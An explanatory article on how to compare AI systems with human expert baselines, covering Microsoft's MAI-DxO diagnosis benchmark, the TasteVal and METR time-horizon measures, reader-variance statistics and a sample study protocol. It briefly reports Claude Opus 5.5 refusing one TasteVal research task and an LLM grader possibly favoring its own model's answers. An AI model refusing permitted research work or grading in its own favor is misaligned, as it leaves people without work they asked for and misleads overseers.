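Nori and colleagues used a language model, which they call the Gatekeeper, to answer as the patient and report test results. It had the complete case file, including the final diagnosis, and rules that physicians had written about what to reveal. If someone ordered a test that the published case didn't mention, it generated a plausible result. In early trials it had replied "Not Available", but that reply revealed which lines of inquiry the real doctors had not followed and discouraged reasonable alternatives.

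Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as potentially problematic. After discussion, they concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis. This is reassuring about obvious leaks, but a model with access to the diagnosis may still generate fictional findings that fit it too neatly.

The preprint's sample transcript shows how much a diagnosis can depend on invented test results. The patient is a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling, and MAI-DxO raises Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder of immune cells, as a possible diagnosis. It lists the results that would support that diagnosis, then orders a biopsy and X-rays of the leg bones. Both results come back as predicted, and the transcript labels both as synthetic. A real biopsy might have missed the affected tissue or given an unclear answer. Physicians faced the same Gatekeeper, so the conditions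 were equal, but results that are always clear give a larger advantage to whoever chooses the decisive test. The score therefore measures the ability to choose tests when results are clearer than they would be in a hospital.

The grader was also a language model, o3. It scored each diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one, and a 4 or 5 counted as correct. An answer earned a 4 if it identified the core disease and missed only a detail that would hardly change the treatment. Because the best version of MAI-DxO also ran on o3, the grader may have favored its own answers.

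To check the grader, Microsoft's in-house physicians graded 56 of the AI's diagnoses and 56 of the human physicians'. Their agreement with the grader had a kappa of 0.70 for the AI's answers and 0.87 for the human physicians'. The lower kappa is weak evidence that the grader was less reliable on the AI's answers, because there were only five disagreements in total. The two kappas fit only one split, with three disagreements on the AI's answers and two on the human physicians'. Simple agreement was therefore 53 out of 56 (95%) and 54 out of 56 (96%). The kappas differ more than these percentages because kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance. That was higher for the AI's answers, since so many of them were correct.

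In four of the five disagreements, the in-house physicians thought the grader had been too strict, so at most one of the 56 AI answers could have received credit it didn't deserve. That would add less than two percentage points to the AI's score. A larger check would be better, but a biased grader is very unlikely to explain a lead of 64 points.

### With references, and with emergency cases

The version that appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026, tested physicians with and without references. The physicians got 22% of the journal cases right without references and 36% with textbooks and online references, while MAI-DxO got 83%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

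Physicians with access to references scored 14 points higher than those without, while the AI's score hardly changed, so its lead fell from 61 points to 47. If the physicians and cases were otherwise comparable, the closed-book rule had accounted for nearly a quarter of the gap. The rule had an even larger effect on the claimed accuracy ratio. Microsoft had claimed a fourfold advantage in 2025, but Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reported that the tool was "more than twice as accurate" as general physicians.

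The 36% could be slightly too high if some physicians came across the published cases while looking things up, and the AI's true lead would then be larger. The second set of cases in the *Science* version avoids most of this risk because it comes from de-identified hospital records. Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain on their *SDBench* page that researchers need credentials and training to obtain these records.

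This second set contains 325 emergency admissions, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). MAI-DxO diagnosed 80.3% of them correctly and generalist physicians 46.8%, a lead of 33.5 points. The lead is smaller on these more ordinary cases, mostly because the physicians did better. The set still omits patients the emergency department sent home, and reweighting can't correct for their absence.

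The physicians in Microsoft's study scored 46.8% while typing questions to a language model. Their score also doesn't mean that physicians misdiagnose more than half of emergency admissions. In the Swiss study of patients admitted to internal medicine, doctors had examined their patients in person, and the hospital's own later diagnosis differed substantially from the admission diagnosis for 12.3% of patients.

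The *Science* version supports the claim that MAI-DxO diagnoses difficult published cases and emergency admissions in a text simulation more accurately than generalists do. On the published cases, it was more accurate even when the generalists could use references. The study did not include specialists or teams, so it doesn't establish how the system compares with them. The 2025 preprint also warned that the journal cases contain no healthy patients, so Microsoft could not measure false alarms on them.

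Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. If those physicians can work normally, the study will reflect usual conditions much more closely. EconoTimes reported no start date.

Until then, researchers will probably keep using the existing human scores. Microsoft has published the benchmark's code, so anyone with access to the cases can test a newer model in an afternoon and compare it with the same physicians. Anyone who does this should state which physician score they are using, because choosing 22% over 36% adds 14 percentage points to any model's lead.

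### Internists and emergency patients

The physicians' specialty caused a public dispute in spring 2026, when *Science* published Brodeur and colleagues' study of OpenAI's o1 model. An earlier preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. Nori and colleagues say it gave the model fixed case summaries, including some from a teaching platform that are easier than the journal's hard cases. The study also included 76 real emergency patients. The model and two internists (specialists in internal medicine) diagnosed each patient at three stages, with more information at each stage.

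The epocrates summary *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that a large language model consistently outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including the emergency cases. The summary suggests that such models may be most useful for second opinions early in a patient's care, when information is limited, but recommends using them only alongside physicians until further studies test them on new patients.

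Some headlines reported this as a victory over emergency room doctors, and editors later corrected them. Kristen Panthagani, the emergency physician who had disputed AHRQ's estimate of deaths from misdiagnosis, objected that the physicians in the emergency experiment were internists, so it did not test emergency doctors. She also argued, as Durrani had about the AHRQ review, that an emergency doctor's main job is to rule out life-threatening conditions, not to guess the final diagnosis.

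Her first objection is clearly right about the headlines, because a study without emergency physicians as readers can't show that AI beats them. But emergency physicians wouldn't necessarily have scored higher than the internists. Internists look after many of the patients whom emergency departments admit, and working out the exact diagnosis is a large part of their job, so they might do better on a test that rewards it. The AI's lead over emergency physicians could therefore be larger or smaller than its lead over the internists in the study.

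Internists are a natural baseline when a patient is about to enter an internal medicine ward, because an internist will soon have to make that judgement anyway, but they are a weaker one for the first minutes of an emergency visit. With only two internists, the study also can't show how well internists in general would do.

Panthagani's second objection is to scoring only the final diagnosis, a problem that recruiting different physicians wouldn't solve. A physician who rules out appendicitis in a patient with stomach pain and refers the patient to a specialist earns nothing if the final diagnosis is Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. A program that suggests Crohn's disease earns full marks even if it never mentions appendicitis.

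To test emergency work, researchers would have to score something other than diagnostic accuracy, such as how often the AI and the physicians recognize that a patient needs urgent treatment and how often they wrongly judge that one does. The Brodeur study supports a claim about second opinions, because o1 diagnosed 76 emergency patients more accurately than two internists who had the same written information. Such a second opinion could be valuable even if o1 could not do the emergency physician's job.

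### Experts with time to prepare

*TasteVal*, the test of how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, treated its human experts very differently. They also worked under largely equal conditions, but the researchers tried to make the human baseline as strong as they could. Here is how its choices compare with those in the 2025 Microsoft preprint:

| Choice | Microsoft preprint | *TasteVal* |
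|---|---|---|
| Experts | 21 generalists, for cases from many specialties | 24 researchers with experience directly related to their task |
| Preparation | None reported | 4 to 16 paid hours and a written literature review |
| Time | No limit; 11.8 minutes per case on average | Up to 120 hours per task |
| References | Forbidden | Internet access |
| AI help | Forbidden | For writing and running code only |
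| Human score | Average physician | Best attempt at each task |

The benchmark has eight tasks from AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model. At least two experts attempted each task. Experts and AI systems described their experiments to the same coding agent, which ran them on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The agent was not told whether the descriptions came from a person or a model. Experts and AI systems had the same limit of 40 hours of computing time.

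*TasteVal* measures how much computing each side needs to reach the same result. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means it needed about 17 hours of computing to match what the experts achieved with 40.

Taking the best human attempt makes this a demanding comparison for the AI, whose own score is an average over six runs per task. The rule works here because every attempt receives a numerical score, so anyone can see afterwards which was best. It would be misleading in diagnosis. The 21 physicians in the Microsoft preprint gave about 14 answers to each case. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being right, at least one would be right in

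1 − 0.8^14 ≈ 96%

of cases. Real physicians share many of their mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. But even 96% would be of little use to a patient, because nobody would know which of the 14 answers to believe.

Some of the conditions that *TasteVal* sets equally for experts and AI are not equal in practice. A model can work through all 120 hours of the time limit, which is five full days, but a human has far fewer working hours unless the clock stops when people go home. An expert attempt also cost much more, averaging $9,123, including a salary of $119 an hour, compared with $282 for a run by Opus 5.5. A laboratory could pay for 32 runs by the model for the price of one expert attempt, so *TasteVal* suggests that spending equal amounts would favor the AI even more.

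Splitting the work between a researcher and a coding agent could also have favored either the experts or the AI. *TasteVal* checked this for one AI model by letting Claude Opus 4.8 do both jobs, and its multiplier was similar (0.80, compared with 0.84 under the split). Nobody ran the same check with people. Experts who are used to writing code may notice things in it that a report leaves out, or they may be glad to hand the coding to someone else.

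*TasteVal* also shows why a human baseline doesn't carry over to a new version of a test. In four tasks, the researchers hid the scoring method from the models, because real research often lacks a clear measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12, slightly better than the experts, to 0.54, about half as good as experts who had known the scoring method. Those experts would probably have done worse without it too, so 0.54 is a lower limit on how the model compares with experts when neither knows the scoring method.

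By contrast, when models refused a task, *TasteVal* excluded it from the comparison for both models and humans. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, and its multiplier on the other seven was 2.25, almost the same as before.

The result supports the claim that, on small AI research problems with quick, clear scoring, Opus 5.5 uses computing time more efficiently than the best of a few well-prepared experts who have no AI help with their ideas. It doesn't show that the model is better at research as a whole, since neither the experts nor the models chose the problems. The strongest experts were also better at judging whether a result was real. They first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check.

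A study of whether a laboratory still needs its experts would have to compare the model working alone against experts who are free to use it.

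## Calculating the difference and its uncertainty

The AI's lead is its score minus the experts' score, or A − H. A study tests only some of the experts and cases that the claim covers, so part of any lead may be due to chance.

### Many answers from few people

Suppose two physicians each judge the same 1,000 cases and average 70% correct. If their 2,000 answers were independent, the standard error (the typical distance between a sample's average and the true one) would be

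√(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000) ≈ 1.0 point.

The answers aren't independent. If one of the two is unusually good, all 1,000 of that physician's answers are more likely to be right. A hard case also lowers both physicians' scores at once. When every reader judges every case, the variance of the human average is

Var(H) = R / J + C / K + E / (J × K),

where J is the number of readers and K the number of cases. R is the variance of the readers' true accuracies, meaning the scores they would get on an unlimited number of cases. C is the variance in how hard the cases are. E is the remainder, such as a kidney specialist's extra skill on kidney cases or a moment's inattention.

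More cases reduce the terms with C and E but not the term with R. If physicians' true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, sampling 2 physicians leaves a standard error of 10 / √2 = 7.1 points, however many cases they judge. Sampling 21 physicians reduces it to 10 / √21 = 2.2 points. Brodeur and colleagues' emergency experiment had 2 physicians, and Microsoft's preprint had 21.

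For answers marked right or wrong with an average of 70%, the three variances add up to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If R is 0.01 (a standard deviation of 10 points), C is 0.09 and E is 0.11, the standard errors are:

| Physicians | Cases | Answers | Standard error if answers were independent | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 3.2 points | 8.0 points |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.0 points | 7.2 points |
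| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 1.0 points | 3.8 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.3 points | 2.4 points |

Two physicians answering 1,000 cases each give 2,000 answers, as do 20 physicians answering 100 cases each, but the standard error is almost twice as large with two physicians.

In practice, two readers are even less informative, because researchers have to estimate the standard deviation from two scores. If the physicians score 70% and 80%, the estimated standard error is 5 points. A 95% interval based on two scores extends 12.7 standard errors on either side of the average, instead of the usual two or so. Here that is 64 points each way.

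Researchers can avoid this problem by making a narrower claim. If they claim only that "the program outscored these two internists", they can drop the reader term, and the uncertainty comes only from the choice of cases and the internists' inconsistency.

### Comparing both sides on the same cases

If the AI and the experts answer the same cases, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and much of the effect cancels in the subtraction. Suppose a program and one physician judge 200 cases:

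| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program right | 135 | 25 |
| Program wrong | 15 | 25 |

The program is right on 160 cases (80%) and the physician on 150 (75%), a lead of five points. The lead depends only on the 40 cases where one was right and the other wrong. A paired analysis uses this and gives a standard error of

√(25 + 15 − 10² / 200) / 200 ≈ 3.1 points.

Treating the two scores as if they came from different cases would give 4.2 points. An unpaired study would need about 75% more cases to be as precise. Even with pairing, if the two were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 would occur about 15% of the time, so this lead could easily be luck.

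With several physicians, researchers can calculate for each case the gap between the program's score and the share of physicians who were right. The standard error of the lead is then approximately

√(variance of physicians' scores / J + variance of gaps / K).

Suppose 10 physicians judge 100 cases, and the standard deviation is 10.5 points for the physicians' scores and 45 points for the gaps across cases. The standard error is √(10.5² / 10 + 45² / 100) ≈ 5.6 points, so a lead of 10 points has a 95% interval of roughly −1 to +21. Doubling the number of cases would reduce the standard error to 4.6 points, while doubling the number of physicians would reduce it only to 5.1, so this study would benefit more from adding cases. The formula slightly overstates the uncertainty because the physicians' scores differ partly through luck on these particular cases.

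### Multi-reader, multi-case methods

Researchers in medical imaging call this a multi-reader, multi-case design. According to *EVALUATION OF VGC ANALYZER BY COMPARISON WITH GOLD STANDARD ROC SOFTWARE*, Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz proposed one of the standard methods, Obuchowski and Rockette proposed the other, and Hillis and colleagues later unified the two. Software designed for a single reader forces researchers to pool all the readers' answers, which hides the differences between readers.

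The Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method works out how much each case contributes to a reader's score. It recalculates the score without that case and takes

K × (score on all cases) − (K − 1) × (score without this case).

For accuracy, the result is 1 if the reader got the case right and 0 if not. The same formula works for the AUC, even though the AUC can't be calculated for a single case. An analysis of variance then separates the variation among readers from the variation among cases. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* used this method to compare cardiologists' AUC with and without help from AI.

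Obuchowski and Rockette start from each reader's overall score. In the version in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, the AUC of reader j under condition i is

μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

Here μ is the overall level, τᵢ is the effect of the condition (such as having AI help), Rⱼ is the reader's general skill, (τR)ᵢⱼ is the extra effect of that condition on that reader, and εᵢⱼ is the error. The errors are correlated because the readers read the same cases. The model has separate covariances for the same reader under different conditions, different readers under the same condition, and different readers under different conditions. For accuracy, the covariance between two readers under the same condition equals the case term C / K in the formula above.

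This model treats both readers and cases as random samples, so the conclusions apply to other readers and cases of the same kind. Researchers can also simulate a study before paying for it. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* explains how to choose settings for a widely used simulation, which generates individual ratings with separate effects for the reader, the case and the combination of the two.

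These methods compare two conditions with the same readers, and Rⱼ cancels out because a skilled reader is skilled in both. It doesn't cancel when the comparison is between an AI and the readers. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points for physicians' skill but only 3 points for the benefit they get from AI help. With 10 physicians and unlimited cases, the standard error is 3 / √10 = 0.9 points for the benefit of AI help and 10 / √10 = 3.2 points for the AI's lead over physicians. A panel large enough to test whether AI helps physicians may therefore be far too small to test whether AI beats them.

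### Which experts the program has to beat

Suppose five physicians answer yes-or-no questions. One is guessing and scores 50%, and the others score 78%, 80%, 82% and 85%. Their average is 75%. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of the five is right about 91% of the time. Three programs then compare as follows:

| Program's accuracy | Above the average physician (75%) | Above most physicians (over 80%) | Above the best physician (85%) | Above the majority vote (91%) |
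|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | Yes | No | No | No |
| 81% | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 87% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The program that scored 77% beats the physicians' average but only one of the five physicians, because the one who guessed lowered the average. Real physicians share many mistakes, so a vote among them would gain less than the vote in this example does.

Showing that a program beats most experts requires testing more experts than researchers might expect. If a program outscores all five physicians in a study, the exact 95% interval for the share of physicians it would outscore has a lower limit of 0.025^(1/5) ≈ 48%, so the program could still lose to slightly more than half of the profession. Outscoring all 21 physicians in a study raises the lower limit to 84%. Both limits assume that the physicians are a random sample and that there are enough cases to rank each of them correctly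 against the program.

The highest score in a group of experts is partly luck. If 20 physicians are all truly 70% accurate and judge 50 equally hard cases, the highest score will be about 82% on average. To test whether a program beats the best expert, researchers can use half of the cases to identify that expert and the other half to compare the two.

### Equal numbers of attempts

Suppose an expert and a program each have a 40% chance of solving a problem on any attempt, and their attempts are independent. The best of three attempts succeeds

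1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

of the time. Setting the best of three experts against one attempt by the program would make the experts look almost twice as good. Giving the program three attempts and each expert one would have the opposite effect.

An unequal comparison can still be informative if the disadvantaged side wins. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts. If it had lost, nobody could have concluded that a typical expert was better.

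For a fair comparison, both sides need the same number of attempts and the same way of choosing among them. If the program submits the majority answer from five runs, the experts should submit the majority answer from five people. If the goal is to measure what a company gets for its money, equalizing the cost may be fairer than equalizing the number of attempts.

### Superiority and non-inferiority

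A program is superior if it is better than the experts, and non-inferior if it is not worse than them by more than a stated margin. Showing superiority requires the whole 95% interval for A − H to lie above zero. Showing non-inferiority with a margin of 3 points requires the whole interval to lie above −3.

| AI's lead (95% interval) | Superior? | Non-inferior, with a 3-point margin? |
|---|---|---|
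| +5 points (+1 to +9) | Yes | Yes |
| +1 (−2 to +4) | Not shown | Yes |
| −2 (−2.8 to −1.2) | No, it is worse | Yes |
| +2 (−6 to +10) | Not shown | Not shown |

The program in the last row has a bigger lead than the one in the second row, but the study was too small to show whether that lead is real. Researchers sometimes describe such a result as "no significant difference" and conclude that the AI performs as well as doctors. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a very small study is likely to find no significant difference even when the AI and the doctors perform differently.

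Showing non-inferiority is often enough for a program that is cheaper or available at night, but the margin has to reflect how much extra harm patients would accept for those benefits. Researchers also need to set the margin before they see the results, since almost any program is non-inferior if the margin is wide enough.

A narrow margin takes many experts. If physicians' accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval extends less than 3 points each way only when

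1.96 × 10 / √J < 3,

which requires at least 43 physicians even with unlimited cases. A program exactly as accurate as the physicians would still pass only about half the time. And a bad test can make passing easier: if the cases are so obscure that both sides mostly guess, their scores will be close whatever their skill.

### A yes-or-no judgement against an adjustable score

A radiologist recalls a patient or doesn't, but a program often gives a score from 0 to 1, and someone chooses the threshold above which a score counts as positive. Each threshold gives a different sensitivity and specificity, so the program's possible results form a curve, while the radiologist's result is a single point.

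Comparing the program's AUC with one calculated from the radiologist's single point favors the program. Suppose the radiologist has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Joining that point to the corners of the graph with straight lines gives an AUC of (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85. A program whose curve runs through the same point would have an AUC of about 0.93 if its scores for sick and healthy people follow bell curves of equal width. It would appear to lead by 0.08, even though it finds just as many sick people at the radiologist's specificity.

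It is better to set the program's threshold so that its specificity matches the radiologist's, then compare sensitivities. Researchers should choose the threshold on separate cases, because one tuned on the test cases can benefit from chance patterns in them. If the specificities still differ slightly on the test cases, researchers should report sensitivity and specificity for both the program and the radiologist.

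Averaging several radiologists' scores before comparing them with a program's also gives the program an undeserved advantage. Suppose two radiologists are equally skilled, but one recalls more patients (95% sensitivity, 60% specificity) than the other (60% sensitivity, 95% specificity). Their average is 77.5% on both measures. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an equally skilled program with a threshold midway between theirs would score 83% on both, so it would seem to beat them by more than five points. Matching the program to each radiologist's own specificity, then averaging the differences in sensitivity, correctly gives a difference of zero.

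Researchers can also ask readers for a confidence score with each decision, which gives each reader an ROC curve. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* collected both for every case. AI assistance modestly improved the readers' AUC but did not significantly change their diagnostic accuracy. The two results can differ because accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on the readers' decision threshold.

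### When the baseline is a time

METR, a research nonprofit, measures AI systems by their 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

They estimate the horizon h by fitting a curve to each model's results. The chance of completing a task that takes people time t is

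1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. With a horizon of two hours and β = 1, the model completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

If every human time were twice as long, the estimated horizon would also double, even though the model had not changed. An error in the human baseline therefore becomes an error in the AI's result.

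Most of the human times come from contractors who averaged about five years of relevant experience. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents while METR recorded their screens. They earned bonuses for finishing and for being faster than others. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in one hour and four hours give √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Where nobody succeeded or METR had no usable attempt, researchers estimated the length. For seven long research tasks, METR fixed the length at eight hours and required the AI to match the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

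By 2026, the test had grown to 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that people typically made about four attempts at each task and that 29% of the task lengths were set by experts rather than measured.

### What happened to the failed attempts

METR used 286 successful attempts for its longer tasks in 2025. Kwa and colleagues report 558 attempts in total in one passage and about 460 in another, which covers fewer tasks. By either count, a large share of the attempts had no effect on the task lengths.

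Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, in two and three hours, and two give up after six and eight. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.4 hours, but the four people worked 19 hours in total, or 9.5 hours per completion. If the two who gave up were simply slower, 2.4 hours is much too short an estimate of how long the task takes, and the AI's estimated horizon is too low.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be worst for long tasks, where people often failed more than half the time. They dropped the failures because their payment scheme rewarded contractors for guessing or for giving up early and moving on to a more profitable task, and because some contractors lacked the right expertise. Such failures are weak evidence of how long the task takes a suitable person. It would be best to record why each person stopped, and to count an honest but unfinished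 six-hour attempt as "more than six hours".

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time (how long the best horizon takes to double) changed by less than 10% in every variation, as expected, since multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change how fast they grow. The trend could be wrong if the bias grows with task length, for example because METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest contractors. ErnestScribbler could not test this.

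Random errors in the human times have the opposite effect. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction would cut those horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

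### Whose time counts

In a small experiment on real problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a horizon of two hours in contractor time would be only 7 to 24 minutes in maintainer time. METR therefore advises in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treating a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer, rather than someone who knows the project, could do in two hours.

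A horizon also doesn't show that a model beats people at tasks of that length, since by definition the model fails half of them. Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon for their contractors in the same way as for models and got about 1.5 hours, although METR paid the contractors to work for up to eight. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low because of the payment scheme, and warn against comparing it directly with a model's. Such a comparison would suggest that OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes in the same paper, had overtaken the contractors.

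Equal ratios of time don't necessarily mean equal progress, either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Why measurement is getting harder

The strongest models now complete most of the tasks on which METR timed people. The tasks behind its original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). That same month, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, partly because the longest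 tasks are few and the human times for them are more often guesses.

With so few long tasks, the result depends heavily on which ones are included. Leaving out the 34 public tasks reduced the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7. The estimate also depends on the choice of curve. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because fewer failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements on this set of tasks were unreliable above 16 hours.

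In METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The report's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Timing four human attempts at a 27-hour task would take 108 hours and cost about $12,900 at the $119 an hour that *TasteVal* counted for its experts, and some of the attempts would probably fail.

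Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that depend on judgement, where no program can check the answer. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A time horizon needs a clear line between success and failure, which such work often lacks. Comparing models with experts would require experts to do the same work and judges to score both. Disagreement between judges would add to the uncertainty from the choice of experts and tasks.

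## Writing the protocol and wording the claim

A protocol is a written plan that researchers complete before they see any results. Without one, they can choose the scoring method, drop awkward cases and word the claim after they know which choices favor the AI. A hypothetical study of a diagnostic program shows what a good protocol contains.

### The claim and the pilot

The researchers start with the sentence they hope to publish: "Given the emergency department file of an adult who arrived short of breath, the program names the main cause correctly more often than the average emergency physician does." The file contains the first notes, the early blood tests and the chest X-ray report. Each side gives one diagnosis in a few words, which can be "no serious disease". Because emergency physicians mainly need to catch dangerous conditions, the researchers also plan to score how many dangerous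 causes, such as clots in the lungs, each side misses.

In the pilot, five physicians and the program diagnose the same 20 patients. None of these physicians or patients appear in the main study. The researchers use the pilot to find unclear instructions and files that give away the answer, and to measure how long a case takes, here six minutes. The graders practice on the 120 answers. But five physicians are too few to estimate how much physicians' scores vary. If the five scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 6 to 29, so the researchers take it from larger studies.

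They also score a naive baseline, a deliberately weak entry that any serious attempt should beat. *TasteVal* includes one for every task. In this study, the baseline is a rule that always answers "heart failure", the most common cause. If the pilot physicians barely beat that rule, the files probably contain too little information to test anyone's skill.

### Sample sizes and a decision rule

The main study uses 600 consecutive patients from three hospitals and 40 physicians who work elsewhere. Each physician diagnoses 60 patients, so four physicians see each patient. If physicians' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the gaps between program and physicians have one of 45 points across cases, the standard error of the lead is about

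√(10² / 40 + 45² / 600) ≈ 2.4 points,

and the 95% interval extends 4.7 points each way. The study would detect a true lead of seven points about four times in five, but a true lead of three points only about one time in four. Ten physicians with 240 patients each would cost about the same, but the standard error would be more than three points.

| Who | Work | Hours and cost | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
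| 5 pilot physicians | Diagnose 20 patients each | 10 hours, $1,500 | Enough to find faulty instructions |
| 40 physicians | Practice for an hour, then diagnose 60 patients each | 280 hours, $42,000 | Limits the uncertainty from the choice of physicians to 1.6 points |
| 3 specialists on the reference panel | Diagnose all 600 patients from later scans and 30 days of follow-up | 300 hours, $60,000 | Two can outvote one who slips |
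| 2 graders, plus a third for disagreements | Compare about 1,800 different answers with the panel's diagnoses | 35 hours, $7,000 | Two independent grades show how reliable the grading is |
| 2 reviewers | Re-examine about 450 cases | 75 hours, $15,000 | The panel shouldn't review its own verdicts |

The whole study takes 700 hours of expert time and costs $125,500.

The researchers then write down what they will conclude from each possible result:

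- If the whole interval for the lead is above zero, the program is more accurate.
- If the interval includes zero but lies entirely above −5, the program is at most five points less accurate.
- If the whole interval is below zero, the physicians are more accurate.
- If none of these applies, the study could not tell.

They add that if the program misses more dangerous causes than the physicians do, the published claim must include that finding. They register the plan publicly, with a date, before anyone opens the 600 files.

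### Freezing the program and collecting answers

Freezing the AI system means recording its exact version, instructions, tools and settings, then changing nothing until it has answered every case. A company may update an online model without renaming it, so the researchers record the dated version and run all 600 cases on one day. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), CONSORT-AI, a guideline for reporting clinical trials of AI, adds 14 items to the standard checklist, including the algorithm's version.

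The program answers each case once, as each physician does. A refusal counts as wrong, because a patient would get no diagnosis. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can do biology tasks relevant to weapons, instead corrects its scores for refusals. That makes sense when the question is what a model could do if someone got around its safeguards.

The physicians may consult a fixed library but not AI. *ABC-Bench* set a similar ban for its biologists and enforced it using screenshots from the freelancing platform Upwork and by comparing their work with AI-written answers. That comparison would fail here because a physician and an AI can both write "pneumonia" independently, so the researchers record the physicians' screens.

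### Grading, review and publication

The graders must not know who wrote an answer. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes unusually thorough precautions in a comparison of two AI systems. Its graders saw transcripts labeled with random codes and didn't know the hypothesis or that the transcripts came in pairs. The researchers removed formatting marks and excluded graders who had recently published on AI in psychiatry. The graders first scored five practice transcripts alone, then spent 90 minutes agreeing on how to use the scale. Citations can also reveal who wrote an answer, so *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) treated its comparison of answers with citations as secondary.

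Short diagnoses are easier to disguise. The researchers put every answer in the same plain type and merge identical answers for the same patient, so the same words get the same grade. They also borrow a rule from *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed protocol for testing AI in companies. If the graders' kappa is below 0.6, the researchers revise the scoring rules and leave the AI system alone. They do this with the pilot answers because changing the rules after seeing those from the main study could favor one side.

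The graders will mark at least one answer wrong, from the program or a physician, for about 400 patients. The two reviewers examine all of these cases and 50 others. They see the panel's diagnosis and the rejected answers in random order, without labels. Suppose they correct the diagnosis for 24 patients, or 4%. By the formula for imperfect reference standards, errors in 4% of cases could have changed the lead by up to eight points. After the researchers rescore everyone, the program's score falls from 79% to 78% and the physicians' rises from 71% to 72%. The lead shrinks from eight points to six, with an interval of 1 to 11.

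The whole interval is above zero, so the researchers may publish their claim, with the details that limit it:

"The March 2026 version of the program was given the files of 600 consecutive adults who arrived short of breath at three emergency departments. It named the main cause in 78% of cases, compared with 72% for the average emergency physician. It missed 18 of 150 dangerous causes, compared with an average of 15 for the physicians, a difference that could be due to chance."

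Finally, they publish a table with one row for each of the 3,000 answers, giving the patient's number, the reader's code, the answer, every grade and the time taken. Anyone can then reweight the cases or try another analysis. They withhold the patient files to protect the patients and keep the cases out of future training data.

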